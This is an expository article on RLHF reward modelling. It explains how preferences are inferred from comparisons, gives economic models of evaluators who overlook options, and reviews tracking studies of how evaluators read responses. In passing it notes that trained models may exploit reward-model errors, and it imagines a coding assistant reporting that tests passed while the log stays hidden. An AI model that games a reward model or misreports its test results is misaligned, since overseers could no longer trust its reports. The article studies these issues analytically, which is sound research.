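# Learning human preferences from comparisons when evaluators do not consider every option

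## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what they assume about attention

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments about its output. Before RLHF, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but also leads it to reproduce much of what is harmful or unhelpful in that writing. In RLHF, people called *evaluators* compare responses to the same prompt. The set of responses shown to an evaluator is the *menu*. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which response the evaluator will pick. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

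Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). In mathematics or programming, a developer can sometimes check an answer by rule instead. Nobody can check the pace or originality of a story that way, which is why Wang, Zeng and colleagues still regard human preferences as a critical ingredient (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). Developers can also reuse earlier comparisons through a reward model already trained on them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, includes an RLHF stage that uses no new human judgments and trains against the scores of an existing open reward model.

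### What evaluators see and report

In most reward-model data, evaluators compare two responses. Each pair in Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset contains responses to the same prompt from two different language models. The evaluator chose one of six verdicts, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid, and added a justification of one or two sentences. The dataset holds 40,476 such pairs, with three to five evaluators for each. The preceding conversation averages 2,638 characters and each response 1,695, so reading everything for one judgment means reading an average of 6,028 characters, or roughly a thousand English words. For programming tasks, the total is 7,545 characters.

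When several evaluators judge the same menu, developers have to combine their verdicts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates this step from fitting the reward model. Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. They left ties out of reward-model training.

By 2022, OpenAI had already used rankings of longer menus to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which was quicker than collecting pairs one at a time. A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise verdicts, so a menu of four yields 6 and a menu of nine yields 36. These verdicts were so closely related that the reward model overfitted in a single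 pass when the developers shuffled them all together, so they instead processed all the pairs from one prompt at once. Each response in a menu of nine appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so an evaluator who places one response without considering it compromises eight verdicts.

A third format asks only for the best response. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used it for Community Alignment, a Meta dataset with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 evaluators in five countries. Evaluators picked their favourite of four responses, which the paper describes as typically the largest number offered in preference datasets. This gives less information than a ranking. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, it leaves the order of the three losing responses unknown, whereas PRISM, another public dataset, has a rating from 1 to 100 for every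 response. Researchers still turn best-of-four choices into pairs by matching the winner with each loser. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, converted 3,144 choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 comparisons. Each pair is then treated as a judgement that the winner is better than that loser, even if the evaluator never looked at the loser.

Evaluators sometimes disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. The InstructGPT evaluators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. A model of such data therefore has to predict how often an evaluator will choose a response, rather than a fixed winner.

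### From choice frequencies to scores

The standard tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A chosen over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Put the other way round, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals r(A) − r(B), the *reward gap*.

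Suppose evaluators choose A over B 80% of the time. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The gap would be 0.41 if they chose A 60% of the time, 2.94 at 95%, and zero at 50%. Scores of 1.39 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101.39 and 100, so the data determine only the gap. Economists and statisticians say that comparisons *identify* differences between scores but not their level.

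Developers find the scores by minimising a loss. For one comparison it is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

which is small when the reward model already puts the winner well ahead and large when it has the order wrong. To see that this loss recovers the log-odds, let p be the share of occasions on which evaluators choose A and d the gap that the reward model assigns. The average loss is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

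and its slope is σ(d) − p, which is zero exactly when σ(d) = p. With p = 0.8 and a starting gap of zero, the loss is 0.69 and the slope is −0.3, so training widens the gap. At a gap of 1.39 the loss has fallen to 0.50 and the slope has vanished. A wider gap would cost more on the 20% of occasions when B wins than it would save on the rest.

Real datasets rarely show how often evaluators choose one response over the other in a single pair. In PRISM and in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, each prompt has one evaluator, according to a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The reward model is a neural network that computes the score from the text, so it pools what it learns from similar responses. The 80% in the example is therefore better read as a frequency across many comparable pairs.

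The model treats win frequency as a measure of *preference strength*, so the more often one response beats another, the larger the gap between them. These gaps add up. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the gap between A and C must be 2.77, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C 94% of the time, even if no evaluator has compared them.

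The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the rule to longer menus. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes it as repeated choice of the best remaining option. The probability that an evaluator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C is the probability of picking A from all three, multiplied by the probability of picking B from the two that are left:

exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B) + exp r(C)] × exp r(B) / [exp r(B) + exp r(C)].

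With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A best-of-four choice needs only the first factor, which has four terms in its denominator. If A has a score of 1.39 and its three rivals have scores of zero, evaluators should pick A with probability 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 57%, although A would beat any one of them 80% of the time. The early Starling models used a loss of this type, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The alternative is to break a ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* notes that this keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. Both methods include every response on the menu at its full score, with no term for whether the evaluator read it.

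### How the scores steer the trained model

Once the reward model is ready, its scores take the place of the evaluators. The language model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a language model trained on score alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average score minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. The best solution has a simple form:

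new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score/τ).

In this formula, a reward gap has a larger effect as τ gets smaller. If the starting model was equally likely to write two responses, and their rewards differ by 1.39 as in the example, the trained model is 4 times as likely to write A as the other response at τ = 1. The ratio rises to 16 at τ = 0.5 and to 4 to the tenth power, about a million, at τ = 0.1. Training in practice only approximates this solution, but it can still turn a moderate gap into near-certainty, and just as easily when the gap has the wrong sign.

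The choice of comparisons can also make a large difference in practice. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model against different reward models. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model fitted to their English-language data, and to 69.8 with the one fitted to their multilingual data. (The training prompts differed as well.)

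Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the score gap expressed through the language model's own probabilities. It therefore relies on the same link between choices and scores, so the question of attention applies to it too.

### From "chosen" to "preferred"

An observer can record a person's choices but has to infer their preferences. Economists call this approach *revealed preference*, a theory Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a person takes one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the observer concludes that the person prefers the first. Because people vary in what they choose from the same menu, economists later developed *random utility models*, in which the value of each option fluctuates at random and the person takes whichever option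 is worth most at that moment. The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models are both random utility models.

Inferring a preference from a choice requires that the person considered the rejected option. Wei (2022), in *Random Attention Span*, gives the example of a menu of apples and bananas. If people choose apples more often, a random utility model implies that they prefer apples, but they may not have seen the bananas. Economists call the options a person considers the *consideration set*, and random utility models assume that it is always the whole menu.

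Suppose that 80% of shoppers take apples and the rest take bananas. If we assume that every shopper considered both fruits, the estimated reward for apples is 1.39 higher than for bananas. Apples would also have an 80% share if every shopper preferred bananas and saw the apples, but only one in five noticed the bananas. That one would take bananas and the other four would take apples. The two populations have opposite preferences but produce identical data, so observing more shoppers cannot distinguish them.

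*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines the same problem in machines that learn from people. In its example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the one that costs more and holds fewer peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The packaging has *salience*, meaning that it makes the pack likely to be considered, whatever the quality of the contents. In simulations, a wrong assumption about which options a person considered often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error tested. But some errors caused severe losses, and in the most extreme case the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Because the simulations used grid worlds, they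 cannot establish how often severe cases occur when people evaluate text.

Data collectors take precautions against inattention. Zhang and colleagues used attention tests, and Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which even the three closest verdicts differed widely, partly because such a spread suggests that evaluators "missed important aspects". A filter based on disagreement can catch one person's lapse but not an oversight that evaluators share. Salience is likely to produce shared oversights, since the length or dullness of a response affects every evaluator.

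Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes a milder form of the problem, in which evaluators look at both responses but have limited capacity to tell them apart. An even split may then mean that the responses are similar in worth ("hard because close") or that they differ greatly but few people notice ("hard because hidden"). The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small reward gap in both cases. Choices may also fail to reflect preferences for reasons other than inattention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that evaluators often have no settled opinion to report, which can be true even of someone who has read every word.

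Economists have developed explicit models of a narrower problem, in which an evaluator overlooks a response altogether. Some of these models, including Wei's, use the time people take to choose, on the reasoning that those who take longer have probably seen more of the options. For reward models, the remaining questions are whether unobserved inattention biases their scores and whether response times can correct the bias.

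## Models of choice from a random subset of the options

Marketing researchers have used the idea of a consideration set since the 1960s, because shoppers ignore most of what is on sale. Dean's lecture slides *Bounded Rationality I* (2022) list the evidence that persuaded them, including shoppers' own reports and observations of what people looked at in supermarkets. Economists took up the idea later and asked what it implies when nobody can observe the consideration set. In most of their models, the evaluator has a fixed preference ordering, considers a random subset of the menu on each occasion (the consideration set), and picks the best response in it.

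### The attention rule and the choice equation

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, give the general form. Let S be a menu and T any non-empty part of it. The attention rule μ assigns to each T the probability μ(T|S) that the evaluator considers exactly the options in T. For each menu these probabilities add up to 1. The choice frequency of an option a is then

π(a|S) = sum of μ(T|S) over every T within S in which a is the best option.

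For a pair in which the evaluator prefers A, this gives π(A) = μ({A, B}) + μ({A}) and π(B) = μ({B}), so the evaluator chooses B only when they overlook A. The shoppers who all preferred bananas fit the same equation, with μ({apples, bananas}) = 0.2 and μ({apples}) = 0.8. If evaluators always considered the whole menu, they would choose the best option every time, so all the randomness in these models comes from attention. In the Bradley–Terry model, it comes from fluctuating values. The equation can describe one person who chooses repeatedly, or a group of people who share a preference ordering but notice different options.

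Without further assumptions, the equation cannot be used to infer preferences. Suppose evaluators choose responses A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If μ({A}) = 0.5, μ({B}) = 0.3, μ({C}) = 0.2 and every larger set has probability zero, the equation gives the observed frequencies under all six possible preference orderings, because each response is the best in a set that contains nothing else. Any other choice frequencies can be explained the same way, by assuming that evaluators consider only the response they choose.

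This loophole remains even when evaluators compare the options they notice. In an early version of *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) allow an evaluator to notice each option independently, with a probability that may change from menu to menu, and to choose nothing if they notice nothing. They prove that any preference ordering still fits any data in which every outcome sometimes occurs. For example, suppose the frequencies are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for nothing. Even the unlikely ordering in which C is best and A worst can fit these frequencies exactly. The evaluator chooses C whenever they notice it, so they must notice it with probability 0.15. They choose B only in the 0.85 of cases where they miss C, so they must notice B with probability 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35. They choose A only in the 0.55 of cases where they miss both, so they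 must notice A with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. In the remaining 0.05 of cases, they notice nothing.

Economists therefore have to restrict μ to learn about preferences. Some specify how the consideration set forms, and others limit how it can change with the menu or with the time taken to choose.

### Independent consideration

The simplest specification is the one in the published paper, Manzini and Mariotti (2014), *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*. The evaluator considers each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), strictly between 0 and 1, regardless of what else is on the menu or what else they notice. An evaluator who considers nothing chooses nothing. To choose a, the evaluator has to consider it and miss everything better:

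π(a|S) = γ(a) × product of (1 − γ(b)) over every b in S that the evaluator prefers to a.

Suppose an evaluator prefers A to B and B to C, but the worse responses are more salient, with γ(A) = 0.2, γ(B) = 0.5 and γ(C) = 0.9. The probability of considering A and C but not B is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.09. The probabilities of the other sets are calculated in the same way.

| Consideration set | Choice | Probability if the evaluator may choose nothing | Probability if the evaluator must choose |
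|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | 0.09 | 0.094 |
| A, B | A | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| A, C | A | 0.09 | 0.094 |
| A | A | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| B, C | B | 0.36 | 0.375 |
| B | B | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| C | C | 0.36 | 0.375 |
| None | Nothing | 0.04 | – |

Adding up the rows gives A 20%, B 40%, C 36% and nothing 4%. The last column shows a variant in which an evaluator who notices nothing looks again until they notice a response. The probability of each response is then divided by 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, which gives 20.8%, 41.7% and 37.5%. In both versions, the evaluator chooses A, the best response, least often.

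The two versions predict different effects when an option such as C is removed. If the evaluator may choose nothing, A stays at 20% and B at 40%, because the evaluator chose C only when they had missed both. The share for nothing rises from 4% to 40%. If the evaluator must choose, A rises from 20.8% to 33.3% and B from 41.7% to 66.7%. If removing one option leaves another's share unchanged, the option that remains must be the better of the two, but this inference is valid only in the version that allows choosing nothing. In that version, given enough different menus, the choice frequencies determine both the preference ordering and every γ.

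Reward-model data seldom include cases where the evaluator chose nothing. In the model, this outcome means that the evaluator considered neither response. Evaluators for HelpSteer3-Preference could declare neither response valid, but someone who does so has presumably read both. A task that an evaluator abandons or lets expire is a closer match.

Independent consideration can also produce cycles from a consistent ordering. In an example from Manzini and Mariotti, the evaluator prefers a to b and b to c, with γ(a) = 4/9, γ(b) = 1/2 and γ(c) = 9/10. Excluding occasions when the evaluator chooses nothing, a beats b 62% of the time, b beats c 53%, and c beats a 53%. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this, because it would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a).

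### Logit attention

Independence is a strong assumption. An evaluator in a hurry may read one response or the other but rarely both, and two responses with similar headings may draw attention together. Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, allow for such links by giving a weight w(T) to each set of options instead of a probability to each option:

μ(T|S) = w(T) / sum of w(T′) over every T′ within S.

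If the weight of a set equals the number of responses in it, then for a pair, each response alone has weight 1 and the two together have weight 2. The evaluator considers both responses half the time, and the better one wins 75% of comparisons. If the weight is instead one divided by the number of responses, the evaluator considers both only 20% of the time and the better one wins 60%. Independent consideration is the special case in which the weight of a set is the product of its members' odds of being considered, γ/(1 − γ). In the table's example, these odds are 0.25 for A, 1 for B and 9 for C, so the set {A, C} has a weight of 2.25 out of a total of 24, or 0.094, as in the last column.

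Under logit attention, adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Suppose an evaluator prefers A to B and B to C, and the sets {A}, {B} and {A, B} have weights of 1, 3 and 1. With only A and B available, A is chosen 2/5 of the time, or 40%. Suppose C is then added, and because it resembles A and draws attention to it, {A, C} has a weight of 8, while {C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C} each have a weight of 1. A is now chosen 11/16 of the time, or about 69%. In a random utility model, adding an option cannot raise A's share.

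Brady and Rehbeck (2016) assume that people look at the menu before forming a consideration set. Evaluators might instead decide beforehand what they are willing to read, for instance only responses with code in them, and then apply that decision to whatever menu they get. Brady and Rehbeck point out in the supplement to their paper that this alternative always yields choices consistent with a random utility model, so it could not explain A's gain.

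An online experiment provides some evidence on which rule fits better. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people. They presented every possible menu and required a small mental task to understand each option, at three levels of difficulty. In statistical tests that let preferences differ between people, independent consideration failed at low and medium difficulty but not at high, while logit attention passed at all three. They estimated that 4% of people may have missed their best option at low difficulty, 17% at medium and 24% at high. This rise is what one would expect if limited attention is the cause, but the percentages do not carry over to evaluators of text, because the options were lotteries, which are much quicker to take in than a page of prose.

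### Satisficing search

Neither rule explains why an evaluator stops looking. In *satisficing*, an idea that Herbert Simon introduced to economics in 1955, evaluators examine options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. If none is, they examine the whole menu and choose the best. Aguiar, Boccardi Chalela and Dean (2016), in *Satisficing and stochastic choice*, made this a theory of random choice by letting the order of search vary. The probability that an evaluator chooses a good-enough option is then the probability of reaching it before any other good-enough option. An option that isn't good enough is never chosen unless nothing on the menu is good enough.

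Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, give an example with three options, a, b and c, of which only a and b are good enough. The six search orders have these probabilities: abc 1/12, acb 1/6, bac 1/3, bca 1/24, cab 1/8 and cba 1/4. The person chooses a whenever it comes before b, which happens with probability 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 3/8, and chooses b the other 5/8 of the time. The search stops at the first good enough option, which gives the attention rule μ({a}) = 1/4, μ({b}) = 3/8, μ({a, c}) = 1/8 and μ({b, c}) = 1/4. No consideration set contains both a and b, so the choices give no information about which of the two the person prefers.

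When both responses in a pair are good enough, a satisficing evaluator always chooses the one they read first. If the search order can vary freely from menu to menu, satisficing fits any data, because every option may be good enough and the evaluator may have taken the first one they saw. The theory becomes testable once every option has some chance of coming first, because choices can then be random only among good-enough options.

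Satisficing can be optimal. Dean derives it for someone who loses utility k for each option examined and does not know an option's value before examining it. This person should stop once the best value found so far reaches a threshold u*, at which the expected gain from examining one more option equals k. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that gain is (1 − u*)²/2, so the threshold is 0.8 when k = 0.02 and 0.6 when k = 0.08. The threshold does not depend on how many options remain. So if longer responses take more effort to read, evaluators should accept a lower-value response, even when there are only two to choose from.

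Dean also reports an experiment in which subjects chose from lists of written-out sums, each worth its total. With no time limit, they missed the best option 7% of the time when there were ten short sums and 65% of the time when there were forty long ones. Some of these misses may have been arithmetic errors. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin conclude from their own search experiment that most subjects considered the options in sequence and stopped at one that was good enough.

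### Other reasons for choosing the worse response

Evaluators who read everything can produce similar data if their tastes vary. Independent consideration with a "choose nothing" outcome is mathematically equivalent to a random utility model in which a person is "in the mood" for option a with probability γ(a) and would otherwise rather choose nothing than a. Manzini and Mariotti distinguish the two explanations with the example of a diner who orders one dish and is mistakenly brought another that ranks higher in their ordering. The diner will be pleased if they had overlooked that dish on the menu, but not if they weren't in the mood for it. A similar test for an evaluator is to show them the rejected response after their verdict and ask whether they want to switch.

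Random utility models rule out A's jump from 40% to 69% only if menus are independent of tastes. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) shows that if people with different tastes receive different menus, fully attentive people can generate any pattern of choices. The jump alone therefore doesn't show that evaluators overlooked options. Menus may depend on tastes in datasets where evaluators write their own prompts, because the prompt determines the menu. Assigning menus at random removes this dependence.

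Taste and attention can also vary together. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, assume that the mix of tastes is the same for every menu and that adding options to a menu never makes a given consideration set more likely. They prove that data can contradict the two assumptions together but not either one alone.

*Noise* also differs from inattention. If an evaluator reads two proofs in full but, in 20% of comparisons, misses a subtle gap in one and chooses it, the choice frequencies match those of an evaluator who 20% of the time reads only the flawed proof. If the flaw were instead an opening line that answers the wrong question, the first evaluator would hardly ever choose that proof, but the second would still choose it 20% of the time. Noise of the Bradley–Terry kind also leaves the better response with a majority in every pair, so polling more evaluators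 corrects it. Inattention can give the worse response the majority, in which case polling more evaluators makes the wrong result look more certain.

Some evaluators skip a response for good reason. Theories of *rational inattention* suppose that people give a decision only as much attention as it is worth. Kashaev and Aguiar analyse a menu of three options, exactly one of which is good. Suppose an evaluator initially assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to *a*, *b* and *c* being the good one. Let *v* be the gain from finding it, divided by the disutility of a unit of attention, and let δ = exp(*v*) − 1. The evaluator considers *b* only if δ exceeds 0.5/0.3 − 1 = 0.67, and *c* only if δ exceeds 1/0.2 − 3 = 2. The evaluator therefore considers only *a* when *v* is at most 0.51, *a* and *b* when *v* is above 0.51 but at most 1.10, and all three when *v* is above 1.10.

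The difficulty arises when c is the good option but the stakes are too low for the evaluator to look at it. The outcome is the same as with a low γ(c), but the remedy differs. Higher pay for correct verdicts would bring c into the consideration set of a rationally inattentive evaluator, but would have no effect on an evaluator whose γ is fixed. A rationally inattentive evaluator can also make mistakes among the options they consider. At δ = 3 the evaluator considers every option, but by Kashaev and Aguiar's formula chooses c only (0.2 × 6 − 1)/3 = 7% of the time, though it is the good option 20% of the time. The choice equation excludes such mistakes because it assumes that evaluators always find the best option among those they consider.

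An evaluator may also consider every option but notice only some features. Suppose an evaluator reads two medical answers in full, notices only their tone, and picks the friendlier one, which gives a dangerous dose. Both answers were in the consideration set, so the choice equation treats the verdict as a real preference for the friendlier answer. The equation can account for features when they determine which options are considered. In the psychologist Amos Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, as Cattaneo and colleagues adapt it, some aspect such as "includes a worked example" becomes salient at random, and the person ignores every option that lacks it. If aspect j has probability ω(j), then μ(T|S) is the combined probability of the aspects shared by all the options in T and by no others on the menu S, divided by the combined probability of all aspects that at least one option on the menu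 has. In the medical example, tone changes how the answers compare without eliminating either, so the case is closer to random taste.

Lastly, the relevant *facts may be hidden*. Suppose a coding assistant reports that all its tests passed, and the evaluator can see the report but not the test log. However long the evaluator studies the response, their verdict will depend on a guess about whether the report is true. Manzini and Mariotti restrict their model to people who can evaluate whatever they consider, and contrast such people with a consumer who is unsure of a product's quality. If the evaluator can open the log but doesn't, the problem is again inattention, but to part of a response rather than all of it.

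### Does reading half a response count as considering it?

In the choice equation, an option is either in the consideration set or out of it. Dean's account of sequential search likewise assumes that people fully understand each option before moving on. But evaluators of long responses may well stop partway through one. Suppose response A reads well but has a fatal bug in its last lines, while response B is sound throughout. All evaluators read B in full, but only 40% finish A, and they choose B. The other 60% stop halfway through A and choose it.

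If half-reading a response counts as considering it, 60% of evaluators considered both responses and chose the worse one, which the choice equation rules out. Anyone who counts it this way has to replace "the best option in the set" with "the best option judging by what the evaluator read". They must then model the difference between the two, and the preferences they infer are partly preferences between the responses' openings.

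If it does not count, 60% of evaluators chose a response they had not considered, which the equation also rules out. The equation can still reproduce the frequencies with a preference for B, μ({A}) = 0.6 and μ({A, B}) = 0.4. The preference is correct, but the attention rule is wrong because it implies that 60% overlooked B, when they all read B to the end. A developer who relied on this rule would try to make B more prominent, which would not change the verdicts.

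The second answer works better when the unread half contains a strength. If response A starts badly but ends very well, evaluators who give up on it and choose B behave much as if A had not been an option. Even then, an evaluator who stops early may have considered the response enough to judge it. If it opens in the wrong language, for example, the rest is unlikely to make up for that. One could therefore count a rejected response as considered if reading the rest would not have changed the verdict. A record of how far the evaluator read is not enough to apply this test, because the result depends on what the unread part contains.

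The alternative is to treat attention as a matter of degree, as Xing does with limited capacity and drift-diffusion models do with evidence that accumulates over time. An evaluator then gets some evidence from a half-read response and none from an unread one. This describes partial reading more naturally, but it drops the sharp division between considered and overlooked options that the choice equation depends on.

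## What is known about how evaluators read the responses they compare

Preference datasets usually record which response an evaluator chose but not how they read the responses. A few researchers have tracked evaluators' reading with a mouse cursor or an eye tracker and found that they often leave part of a response unread. There is much less evidence on how often evaluators ignore one response altogether, which is the case the choice equation describes.

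### Tracking reading with a mouse

The most detailed evidence comes from PreferRead, a dataset described in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 300 people to compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. The screen showed blurred text that became legible only under the cursor, so the researchers could record which words each evaluator uncovered and for how long. Each person judged ten of the 1,000 pairs, and each pair had three evaluators. The researchers randomised which response appeared on which side and left out the longest tenth of the items. A prompt and its two responses came to 356 words on average, about a third of what an evaluator for HelpSteer3-Preference has to read for one judgment.

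De Langis and colleagues counted a word as read if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, evaluators read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt. These figures understate how much evaluators read, because in normal reading, people hardly pause on words such as "a" and "the".

The researchers also found that evaluators skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. Responses averaged about 136 words, so these are roughly a sixth and a ninth of a response. (Coverage of 55% would leave about 60 words unread, so the skip count must use a looser definition of reading.) Evaluators rarely skipped the start of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in responses they later rejected. Several evaluators can therefore miss the same error in the last few lines.

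In 54% of trials, evaluators returned to the prompt or to a response after leaving it. They returned to the chosen response in 38% of trials, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected response in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, apparently as a final check.

Agreement between evaluators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Evaluators who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) but covered almost the same share of the words (57% against 58%). Disagreement in this dataset was therefore a sign of difficulty rather than skipping. A developer who discards pairs with conflicting verdicts may remove hard comparisons while keeping poorly read ones.

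The blurred display may have changed how people read. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, seven people complained about the mouse tracking, mainly because it slowed them down, while some of the eight who liked it felt more focused. When reading is slower, finishing a response takes more effort, which encourages skipping, while better focus would discourage it. The instructions also told evaluators to read both responses carefully, which paid evaluators under less scrutiny may not do. The researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than 10% of the words.

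### What eye tracking adds

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they judged responses from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Each person compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The screen showed one response at a time, and participants rated each one before choosing the better one, so nobody could overlook a response by accident. The responses were short, at 58 words on average, and all participants had at least a master's degree. Even so, their eyes did not stop on 51% of the words.

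If educated readers look directly at only half the words when reading a single short response, PreferRead's coverage of 55% is compatible with evaluators having read a response properly. PreferRead's evaluators skipped words mostly towards the end of responses, and skipped more in the responses they rejected, which is better evidence of partial reading.

The participants in the laboratory spent slightly more time per word, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, on responses labeled as rejected in the original dataset. These labels did not come from the participants' own choices. The rejected responses were also shorter, and people may read short texts more closely, so the difference may not be a reaction to quality.

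A third study comes closer to ordinary use. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk pick a topic, ask their own questions about it, and compare two language models' answers side by side. The researchers recorded the workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. Across 695 comparisons, people gave most attention to the early part of a response. They soon finished short responses and went back over them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of long ones.

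Some workers read steadily to the end, others read up to a point and turned back, and some barely read the response at all. Chang and colleagues had screened their 83 workers for how much text they viewed and removed 24 after checking the workers' summaries of the conversations, so incomplete reading is probably more common among unscreened workers. But a webcam can also lose track of a person's gaze, which would look much like incomplete reading in the data.

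### How often evaluators ignore a whole response

De Langis and colleagues do not report how often an evaluator ignored one response completely. Their filter would not have caught this, since someone who read the prompt and only one response would easily have passed the 10% threshold. Their averages still imply rough limits on how often it happened, though the paper does not calculate them.

The number of skipped words gives an upper limit on how often evaluators ignored a rejected response entirely. If every skipped word came from a 136-word response that was ignored entirely, a neglect rate of 21.7/136, or 16%, would produce the observed average of 21.7 skipped words. Evaluators also skipped the endings of responses they had started, so the true rate should be lower unless the ignored responses were mostly short.

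The position of the responses provides another check. Suppose that evaluators always start on the left and, in a share s of trials, choose the left-hand response without looking at the other, as a satisficing evaluator might. In the remaining trials each side wins half the time, because the researchers assigned the sides at random. The left-hand response then wins with frequency

s + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s/2.

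De Langis and colleagues found no significant bias towards either side. If their test statistic (χ² = 0.29) covers all of the roughly 2,940 remaining trials, it corresponds to a split of 50.5% to 49.5%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. This margin treats trials as independent, although each person contributed ten. Even if the left had the advantage, its share is unlikely to exceed 52.3%, which limits s to about 5%. Evaluators therefore seldom ignored a response merely because it came second on the screen. They may still have ignored responses for other reasons, such as length, and this calculation cannot detect neglect by people who were as likely to start on the right as on the left.

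The average number of moves between sections suggests more neglect. Visiting the prompt and both responses takes at least two moves, and each section re-read adds at least one more. The re-reading rates add up to 0.90 sections per trial, so the average would have been at least 2.90 moves if everyone had visited all three sections. De Langis and colleagues report 2.47. In a sizeable share of trials, evaluators may have spent less than a second on one of the sections, too little for the paper to count as reading. That section could have been the prompt, which was sometimes only four words long. The paper may also count moves differently from visits. Evaluators probably do neglect one response completely in some comparisons, but these data cannot show whether this happens in 1% of them or 10%.

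### When people stop reading because the response is bad

Evaluators read less of the responses they reject. De Langis and colleagues propose that evaluators recognise the worse response early and stop reading, although evaluators might instead reject responses because they have not read them. Chang and colleagues also found that people were more likely to prefer a response the further they had read into it, which they explain by saying that people tend to finish what they like. Using reading behaviour raised the accuracy of their preference predictions from about 55%, with the text alone, to 64%, but this does not show that how people read affects what they choose.

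Suppose 100 evaluators compare responses A and B. Thirty of them stop reading B halfway and choose A, and the other 70 read everything and split evenly, so A wins 65 to 35. If B's length put the 30 off, and all of them would have chosen B had they finished it, then B should have won 65 to 35. If B opened with a serious error that nothing later could have made up for, the original result was right. The choices and reading records are identical in both cases. A developer who discards the 30 verdicts as inattentive gets an even split, which is wrong in either case.

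Marketing researchers face the same difficulty when they study shoppers. Yang, Toubia and De Jong (2015) point out that if consumers gather information strategically, what they look at should reveal something about their preferences. Lu and Hutchinson (2017) model the search for a product as a series of decisions about where to look next. Their experiment confirmed that the length of the search changes when shoppers see their preferred products first or last.

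Evaluators in PreferRead skipped about 16 words in the responses they chose and six more in those they rejected. They may have skipped the extra six because they gave up early on bad responses, but that cannot explain the words they skipped in chosen responses, where they would have missed any fault in those words. To find out whether attention affects choice, researchers need something that changes what people read but is unrelated to quality, such as a random position on the screen.

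### Verdicts without a settled preference

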